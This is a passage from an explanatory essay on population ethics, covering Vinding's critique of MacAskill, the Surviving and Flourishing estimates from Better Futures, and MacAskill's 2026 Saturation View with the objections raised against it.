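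Vinding also appeals to experiments by Caviola, Althaus and colleagues. On average, participants wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they thought a population was better than none. In a pilot study that asked 172 people about pushing a button to create a new world, the median answer was 100 to one. But one of the researchers warned in a comment on the essay against reading much into such ratios. In one experiment, participants thought that 72 percent of people had to enjoy the greatest bliss imaginable to outweigh the worst suffering imaginable among the rest. When the rest suffered only very mildly, the required share fell only to 62 percent, so such answers are a poor guide to how much extreme suffering matters.

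MacAskill replied to Vinding that he does argue in chapter 9 that the worst world is much worse than the best is good, and that there was only so much he could do in one chapter for general readers. He also objected that giving extreme suffering priority in every case seems to imply that we should prevent a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of one life of suffering rather than guarantee a trillion lives of bliss. Vinding answered that this mixes up a question about value with a question about tiny probabilities. If both outcomes were certain, he would still prevent one lifetime of the most extreme torture rather than create trillions upon trillions of blissful lives.

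The problem MacAskill raises is serious, since almost anything we do has some tiny chance of causing extreme suffering. But it does little to answer Vinding's main example, because some extreme suffering is close to certain in a civilisation of that size. Saying that the worst world is much worse than the best is good is also not enough, because this only sets an exchange rate between suffering and happiness, and Vinding doubts that there is one. If he is right, no probability of eutopia could make up for the suffering that a large future would contain.

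Another commenter defended trade-offs by pointing out that people knowingly accept labour pains and dangerous jobs for the sake of things they want. A third replied that someone in agony may not agree that later pleasures will make up for it, and that accepting a risk for oneself is different from imposing it on others. The second point is harder for MacAskill, because the people who suffer in a large future will mostly not be the ones who flourish.

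MacAskill has since estimated that, after allowing for moral uncertainty, suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. At a weight of ten, a future with one unit of suffering for every ten units of happiness has no net value. The 44 percent of Americans who reported equal amounts of happiness and suffering would also fall well below zero, unless their answers already included the extra weight. MacAskill still expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create bad things. He suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing suffering on an astronomical scale.

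### Surviving and flourishing

Most of *Better Futures* is about the middle range that chapter 9 left out, though MacAskill focuses on how much good such futures would lack rather than whether they would be bad. He multiplies two numbers, *Surviving* and *Flourishing*. *Surviving* is the probability that we avoid a catastrophe this century that would destroy nearly all future value, such as extinction or an AI takeover. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve. A future is worth 10 percent of the best if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best and a 90 percent chance of extinction.

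MacAskill's main illustration, which is close to his own view, puts Surviving at 80 percent and Flourishing at 10 percent. In expectation, the future is then worth 8 percent as much as the best future. Eliminating every risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risk. These figures show only how much there is to gain, and MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to improve, so he claims only that the two are roughly similar in priority.

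### Why eutopia is a narrow target

The low figure for Flourishing depends partly on the claim that only a narrow range of futures come close to the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. They argue that a rich and contented society could still miss most of what was possible without anyone noticing. It might be far too small or treat digital minds as property. If only conscious experience matters, full lives of striving and friendship could waste resources that would have supported much more bliss. But a universe of blissful machines could be nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, and a future of near-identical lives would fall short if variety matters.

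They illustrate the danger with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034 and one at the 99.9th scores 0.48, so a fairly lucky civilisation gets about 7 percent of the value that a very lucky one does.

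The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A wise society would probably do well on several of them at once. If all five always had the same value, the expected product would be one sixth, more than five times as high. Multiplying the factors also implies that a world completely lacking one of them is worth nothing, however good it is otherwise. This is plausible for happiness but less so for, say, equality.

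The size of the target also depends on one's moral theory. If value grows in proportion to resources, as it roughly does on the total view, the target is tiny. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others, so a civilisation would have to devote most of its resources to almost exactly the most valuable use.

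One might instead put an upper limit on value, so that common-sense utopia is already close to the maximum. If the limit applies to the whole universe, this changes little, because the universe probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity's contribution is so small by comparison that each extra galaxy would still add about as much value as the last.

If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose each has a separate limit, and one solar system's worth of either takes us halfway to its limit. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars that uses one part in 10²² of its resources badly creates a solar system's worth of bad, so it can never achieve more than half of the maximum value, however much good it does.

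Eutopia is easy to reach only on a view that subtracts the bad from the good and then caps the result at a fairly low limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse find such a view implausible. It implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance it is no better than extinction, but that adding one happy solar system would make that future nearly ideal.

They consider only theories that can rank every pair of futures, which they call "a very substantive assumption". Setiya could therefore reject the argument by denying this assumption. If adding good lives makes the world neither better nor worse, a happy society does not lose nearly all possible value by staying in one solar system.

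### The revised estimate

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design them. In "Convergence and Compromise", an essay in the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people will similarly aim at the best futures.

They doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best. People agree on the value of health and wealth today largely because these are useful for almost any goal, and this agreement may break down once technology allows each moral view to pursue its own ideal. Past moral progress does not guarantee more, because oppressed groups won much of it by speaking up for themselves, which chickens and people who don't yet exist cannot do.

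Compromise seems more promising to them. Suppose most people care mainly about life near Earth, while a minority wants to do whatever is best with distant galaxies. The minority could give up its claims near Earth in exchange for galaxies that the others hardly care about, and both groups would get most of what they want.

In 2022 MacAskill put Flourishing at less than 1 percent. The arguments about convergence and compromise moved him closer to 10 percent, and after further analysis he settled on 5 to 10 percent. These are personal judgements, and the essay does not derive them from a model. The higher estimate makes survival more important, because there is more to lose. If the chance of survival is 80 percent and Flourishing is 1 percent, perfecting the future would gain 396 times as much as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. If Flourishing is 5 percent, the ratio falls to 76.

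## The Saturation View, MacAskill's 2026 alternative

In 2022 MacAskill accepted the repugnant conclusion because the ways of avoiding it seemed at least as bad. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft on the website of the research organisation Forethought, he proposed a theory that avoids the conclusion's standard form. He developed it with Christian Tarsney, co-author of the paper on large background populations. MacAskill still thinks there are fairly strong arguments for the total view, but he finds four of its implications very unintuitive.

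The first is the very repugnant conclusion, which Vinding had pressed: enough barely good lives can make up for any number of hellish ones. For example, a world of a billion people at welfare 100 has a total of 100 billion. A world with a trillion people in torment at −100 and 11 quadrillion people at 0.01 has a total of 10 trillion, so the total view ranks it higher.

Extreme fanaticism is a similar problem about risk. Maximising expected total welfare requires giving up a guaranteed outcome, however good, for a gamble that will almost certainly lead to astronomical suffering, as long as the gamble also has a tiny chance of a good enough outcome.

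The third problem is infinity. A world with infinitely many people at welfare 2 has the same total welfare as a world with infinitely many at welfare 1, although the first seems better. If a world also contains infinitely many people who are suffering, its total is undefined.

Philosophers have written much less about the fourth problem. Suppose a future civilisation can run conscious minds on computers and copy them perfectly. On the total view, it should find the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of resources and fill the universe with copies. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

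### Why most theories favour copies

Most other theories have the same problem, because they accept two principles:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in one and nobody is worse off, that world is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of people at each welfare level, they are equally good.

Suppose three people lead very different lives at welfare levels 98, 99 and 100. Pareto implies that raising the first two to 100, without making their lives any more alike, improves the world. Anonymity implies that this improved world is as good as one with three identical copies of the person who was at 100 from the start. So the three copies are better than the original three people. The same reasoning works for any number of people, and MacAskill concludes that anyone who values variety must restrict both principles.

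The idea that copies might be worth less predates the Saturation View. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent found it hard to believe that a billion identical emulations of one person, Alice, would be as good as emulations of a billion different people. He added that a slightly different shade of red in one copy could hardly restore its full value, so a theory that discounts copies must discount near-copies too. Kent suggested measuring the distance between lives but did not work out a theory. He also noted that if lives barely worth living are all drab in the same way, discounting near-copies could block the repugnant conclusion.

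### How the theory works

MacAskill pictures every possible kind of experience as a point on a landscape, with similar kinds close together. On the Saturation View, the value of a world depends on how much of this landscape its experiences cover.

1. Each experience has a *type*, such as awe at a mountain or the pleasure of solving a puzzle. How good the experience is does not count as part of its type.
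2. A good experience adds *intensity* to its own point and, to a lesser extent, to points nearby. Better experiences add more.
3. A function φ turns the total intensity at each point into brightness. It always rises, but ever more slowly, and never reaches its limit of 1.
4. Bad experiences add up separately in the same way. The value of the world is the total positive brightness minus the total negative brightness.

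In the full theory, some points can matter more than others. The value of a world is ∫Cφ(I⁺) − ∫Cφ(I⁻), integrated over the whole landscape, where C is the most value a point can contribute and I⁺ and I⁻ are its positive and negative intensity.

The draft illustrates this with a three-by-three landscape of cells, where φ(x) = x/(x+1). An experience in one of the eight outer cells spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. Suppose red experiences with a total welfare of 8 are in the top left corner, a purple experience with a welfare of 6 is next to them on the top edge, and a turquoise experience with a welfare of −4 is in the bottom right corner. A corner experience covers four cells, so red adds 2 to each of its cells and turquoise adds 1 unit of negative intensity to each of its own. Purple covers six cells and adds 1 to each.

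| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | +3 (red) | +3 (purple) | +1 |
| **Middle** | +3 | +3 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | −1 | −1 (turquoise) |

Since φ(3) is 0.75 and φ(1) is 0.5, the positive side comes to 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The negative side comes to 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

Copies of a single excellent experience can light at most six cells, so a monoculture stays below 6 however large it grows. A world with every kind of excellent experience can approach 9. Barely good experiences, with welfare below 0.01, all belong to the grey type in the centre and light only that cell. A world with only these experiences stays below 1, even with 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

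### What happens to the mere addition paradox

MacAskill keeps transitivity but restricts the paradox's other two premises. In his version, adding good experiences while everyone gains is an improvement if the existing experiences keep their types. Levelling up the worse off at some cost to the better off is an improvement if *all* the experiences keep their types.

A huge world that contains all eight kinds of excellent experience gets slightly better when an even larger number of barely good experiences is added. The next step in the paradox would lower everyone to a barely good level, but in the nine-cell example this turns every experience grey. The restricted levelling premise does not cover that change, and the value falls from nearly 9 to less than 1.

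By Arrhenius's theorem, a theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion has to give up another plausible principle. MacAskill gives up the principle that some fixed benefit is always large enough to outweigh a slight worsening for someone badly off. It fails near the upper limit of value, where no benefit adds much, but he keeps it for benefits in parts of the landscape where little value has been realized. Giving up the general principle, he says, lets the theory avoid repugnant addition, the problem with large background populations described in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*.

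The nine-cell example overstates how strongly the theory resists the repugnant conclusion. In that example, a single corner experience at welfare 4 is worth 2, more than any number of barely good ones. In MacAskill's preferred version, brightness grows almost in proportion to intensity until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies, perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions. Alexander's world A, with 5 billion people at 100, would then presumably still be worse than a world with 100 trillion people at 0.01, because neither world has close to that many near-copies. The theory avoids the repugnant conclusion only because *some* excellent worlds, the very large and varied ones, are better than any number of barely good lives.

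### Why barely good experiences must lack variety

Even that depends on what MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement, the assumption that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the landscape, so the best world made of them is worse than the best world made of better ones. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's forum post about the theory, called this an ad hoc patch and asked why barely good lives couldn't be more varied than excellent ones.

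In the nine-cell example, the eight outer types allow any welfare of 0.01 or more. A vast population at 0.01, spread over all eight, would therefore approach a value of 9 and exceed the value of any given world of excellent experiences. Raising the threshold to 1 would recreate the problem at 1. To avoid it, the full theory needs many kinds of experience that exist only at high welfare.

MacAskill's first defence is that the landscape represents the variety worth having and does not have to match any independent facts about similarity. We can use our moral judgements to decide which variety is worth having, including the judgement that the repugnant conclusion is repugnant. This is legitimate if the aim is to show that someone who rejects the conclusion can have a consistent theory. But it gives no new reason to reject the conclusion, and it should not persuade someone like Huemer, who thinks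 the intuition against the conclusion is unreliable.

MacAskill also appeals to a judgement that can be stated without reference to the repugnant conclusion. A future with only barely good experiences seems a terrible loss because it would contain nothing truly wonderful. Many people will agree, though critics of the repugnant conclusion have always felt this way about Parfit's world of Muzak and potatoes.

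The second defence is that barely good experiences really are less varied. One argument for this is that the range of welfare from zero to barely good is tiny compared with the range above it. But elsewhere in the theory, welfare is not part of an experience's type. A bike ride can be barely good or delightful and still be the same type, so a narrow range of welfare might contain as many types as a wide one. MacAskill's better argument is that creative insight and awe at the sublime may not come in barely good forms at all. This is plausible for some experiences, but nobody has shown that it holds for enough of the landscape.

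The upper limit on brightness needs a defence too. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why brightness should not grow logarithmically, ever more slowly but without limit. If it did, enough barely good experiences would be better than any excellent world. MacAskill can answer that no number of copies of one wonderful experience seems better than a huge world full of different ones. But anyone who doesn't share that intuition has little reason to accept the limit.

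The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that MacAskill fits the map to his own intuitions, when people can find out which lives are worth living only by trying them. On this account, variety matters because it lets people discover what is valuable. That is a good reason to want variety now, but it does not explain why a world of copies would be worse if everything had already been discovered.

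### Who benefits from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the world of copies is obviously better, because moving from it to the varied world would make particular people's lives worse and nobody's better. People in either world need not notice the difference. He quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

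In his May 2026 responses, MacAskill says that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that Thornley's objection would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people. That is right, but it will not persuade people who think only welfare matters, and they are the most likely to hold the total view. MacAskill also cannot simply rely on his earlier case of the child with migraines, in which an outcome was better although nobody gained, because nobody in that case was made worse off for the sake of a pattern.

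His other reply is about choices within a life. Most of us would prefer a long life of many wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the single best moment, even if we could never get bored. Lammens doubts that anyone can really imagine never getting bored. Another problem with the analogy is that a varied life can be better for the person who lives it, but nobody lives the whole universe. MacAskill suggests that "morally speaking, we are all living one life", which would remove this difference, but that claim is much stranger than the one it is meant to support.

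Another worry is that the theory favours inequality. If a billion people already live similar, fairly good lives, it might be better to give extra resources to one person who can become a tycoon, since no tycoons exist yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life differs in kind, not just in how well it goes. He says inequality is never good when variety is held fixed.

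This isn't true of every version of the theory, because the draft allows better experiences to light a wider area. Suppose an experience at 5 lights one cell, while one of the same type at 10 spreads its intensity equally over two. Two people at 5 give their shared cell an intensity of 10, worth 0.91. One person at 10 and another at zero give two cells an intensity of 5 each, worth 1.67 in total. MacAskill could fix this by making the area depend only on the type, as in the nine-cell example, or perhaps by giving enough extra weight to the worse off.

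MacAskill applies the theory to experiences instead of whole lives partly to avoid favouring people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones. This reduces the problem, but people with unusual lives probably also have more unusual experiences.

Some readers thought Alexander had already proposed the Saturation View in his story "Answer to Job", where God explains that two people in perfect bliss are really one person, so making a copy adds nothing. MacAskill points out that on this idea a copy with one background colour changed would count in full, and the best future would be a vast number of almost identical lives. On the Saturation View, a second copy adds almost as much value as the first, whether or not the colour is changed, and the value of further copies of either kind falls only as their number grows.

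On the Saturation View, the best future would span the whole range of possible experiences. This makes eutopia a narrow target, because even a future of joyful, varied human-like lives could leave out most of what alien or digital minds could experience. People who each pursue the best life for themselves might also end up living very similar lives. MacAskill suggests that they could agree to live differently from one another, treating variety as a public good.

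### Risk, infinity and lives elsewhere

The upper limit on value prevents fanaticism. In the nine-cell example, no world is worth more than 9, so a guaranteed world worth 1 is better than any gamble with less than a one in nine chance of something good and otherwise nothing.

The usual argument for fanaticism relies on repeated trades. It seems worth accepting a 0.1 percent risk of getting nothing in return for ten times as much welfare. But after 50,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything falls below one in a sextillion. The total view has no point at which to stop, whereas on MacAskill's view the trades stop being worthwhile once the landscape is nearly full, because ten times the welfare then consists mostly of near-copies and adds too little value to justify the risk.

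Because value has an upper and a lower limit, infinite worlds also get finite values. Adding a few very different lives to a world with infinitely many copies of one life makes it better. But if the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times. A commenter concluded that murder would then make no difference to how good the world is.

The draft grants that the whole landscape may already be full. MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that another good experience always adds at least an infinitesimal amount. This is of limited help, because an infinitesimal gain can only break ties. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the landscape is full should still base nearly every decision on the 1 percent chance that it isn't. Murder would still be wrong, but mainly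 because the landscape might not be full, which is a strange reason.

On the Saturation View, which of two new populations is better can also depend on lives we will never know about, such as those of ancient Egyptians or distant aliens, if their experiences are similar enough to the new ones. On the total view, those lives make no difference. MacAskill regards this dependence as part of valuing variety, and expects it to matter only in extreme cases. He assumes that each experience lights a tiny part of the landscape and that φ stays nearly straight over a long range, so having an identical twin would barely reduce how much a person's life counts. With one function he suggests, φ(x) = x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), brightness halfway to the limit is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line.

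Tobias Häberli replies that the repugnant conclusion is itself about enormous populations. If avoiding it counts in favor of the Saturation View, the view's own strange results at that scale should count against it. This seems fair, and the strangest of those results concern suffering.

### Cheap suffering

If suffering saturates as happiness does, more of it eventually makes almost no difference to the world's value. Suppose four cells in the example already have a negative intensity of 99 each. One more agonising experience at −4 raises each to 100, which lowers the world's value by about 0.0004. A barely good experience at 0.001, in a grey cell with no positive intensity, adds about 0.001. So it would be better to create both than neither, although the agony is 4,000 times as large as the pleasure. Häberli adds that torture is just as bad for its victim when others have been tortured in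 the same way.

MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his theory. He could avoid it by letting suffering add up without limit, but then fanaticism returns. Preventing a tiny chance of a vast number of slightly bad lives could matter more than securing billions of galaxies of bliss.

His defence is that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain enormous suffering already. You can take an option that adds one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is not. If badness has a limit and there is enough suffering already, maximising expected value favours taking the option. The fact that other theories share this problem doesn't make the result any easier to accept. The total view avoids the result but leads to fanaticism.

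The limit on badness could also be further from zero than the limit on goodness. Enough varied suffering would then be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. This would bring MacAskill's view somewhat closer to Vinding's, and MacAskill is unsure whether it would be a flaw. Even so, one more victim could count for almost nothing, which Vinding would presumably find intolerable.

Some readers also denied that a thousand different tortures are worse than the same torture a thousand times over. MacAskill weakly feels that they are worse, but says the theory could treat all suffering as a single type. Suffering would then be discounted more often, because a new kind of torture, which counts in full when types are distinct, would count for less once there had been enough suffering of any kind.

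### Lives of mixed joy and suffering

A newsletter reader suggested that MacAskill's theory could still lead to the repugnant conclusion, because lives barely worth living need not be drab. Someone could have every kind of wonderful experience and almost enough agony to cancel it out, so a vast population of such people need not lack variety. MacAskill accepts that his theory, applied to experiences, implies this version of the conclusion, but says it does not seem repugnant to him.

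The value of a population of mixed lives depends on how varied their suffering is. In the nine-cell example, a vast population with every kind of joy and every kind of suffering is worth close to 0. If all the suffering belongs to one corner type, it covers only four cells, and the world's value can approach 5. In the full theory, one type covers a tiny part of the landscape, so identical suffering would reduce the world's value very little, and that value could come close to the maximum. Mixed lives would then be better than almost any population of purely excellent ones, provided everyone suffered in the same way, a condition that makes the result harder to accept than MacAskill suggests.

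He is commissioning research on what other people think. An older blog post, *Mediocre masses are not what's repugnant*, polled its readers on a similar case. Of those who voted, 57 percent rated the mixed version quite sensible or better, and 21 percent found it about as crazy as the original. The poll is only weak evidence, because fewer than 4 percent of readers voted and the mixed world also lasted much longer than the one it was compared with.

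As of early December 2026, neither the results of MacAskill's survey nor the full paper he is writing with Tarsney appears to be out. He has called the Saturation View probably the best idea he has ever had, "from a purely intellectual perspective", and the most plausible alternative to the total view that he knows of. But he does not claim it is better than the total view.
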